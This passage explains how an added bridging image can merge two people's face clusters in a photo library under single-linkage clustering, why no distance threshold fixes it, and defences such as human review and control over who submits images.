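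This defence does more harm in a photo library, where pictures of the same person vary much more. Suppose Anna has ten recent photographs and ten from her teens. Each set forms a tight group, but the groups are 50 degrees apart. Ben's photographs are 90 degrees from Anna's recent ones, and an attacker adds an image halfway between Ben's photographs and Anna's recent ones. The app uses single linkage, and its owner considers lowering the distance threshold from 0.90 to 0.75.

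| Link | Euclidean distance | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway image to Anna's recent photographs, or to Ben's | 0.77 | Linked | Not linked |
| Anna's recent photographs to her teenage ones | 0.85 | Linked | Not linked |
| Each step of a bridge made of two images | 0.52 | Linked | Linked |

No threshold both keeps Anna's photographs together and blocks the bridge, because the first requires at least 0.85 and the second requires less than 0.77. At 0.90, the bridge adds Ben to Anna's group. At 0.75, the bridge fails, but the app splits her photographs into two groups. The attacker can also get past the 0.75 threshold by adding one more image.

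A photograph of Anna at 20 might link her two groups just as the halfway image links her to Ben. The embeddings alone don't show which link is genuine. Splitting Anna into two groups is usually the less harmful error, because the owner can merge them by hand.

### Human review and control over uploads

People who know the faces can often correct obvious errors. Anna's family would quickly notice Ben in her album, whatever method the attacker used. Human review works much less well when the image looks normal, as many morphs and master faces do. Fordham University summarises advice to combine human review with software and a set procedure for investigating suspected morphs.

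Controlling who may submit images avoids the need to recognise each kind of attack. For passports, this means having a trusted person take the photograph, and Ngan and Grother suggest detection software where that isn't possible. An attacker who knows about this requirement gains little unless they can deceive the photographer or get the photographer's help. It doesn't cause false alarms on genuine photographs, but it requires staff and equipment and makes applying less convenient.

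The same idea could protect a photo library. An app could keep pictures from a shared album out of the owner's groups until the owner approves them. A developer could record who supplied each training picture and, if a contributor turns out to be dishonest, remove all of that person's pictures and retrain the network. Neither measure would stop a trusted person from adding altered images, and a company that copies photographs from the web has little control over who supplied them.
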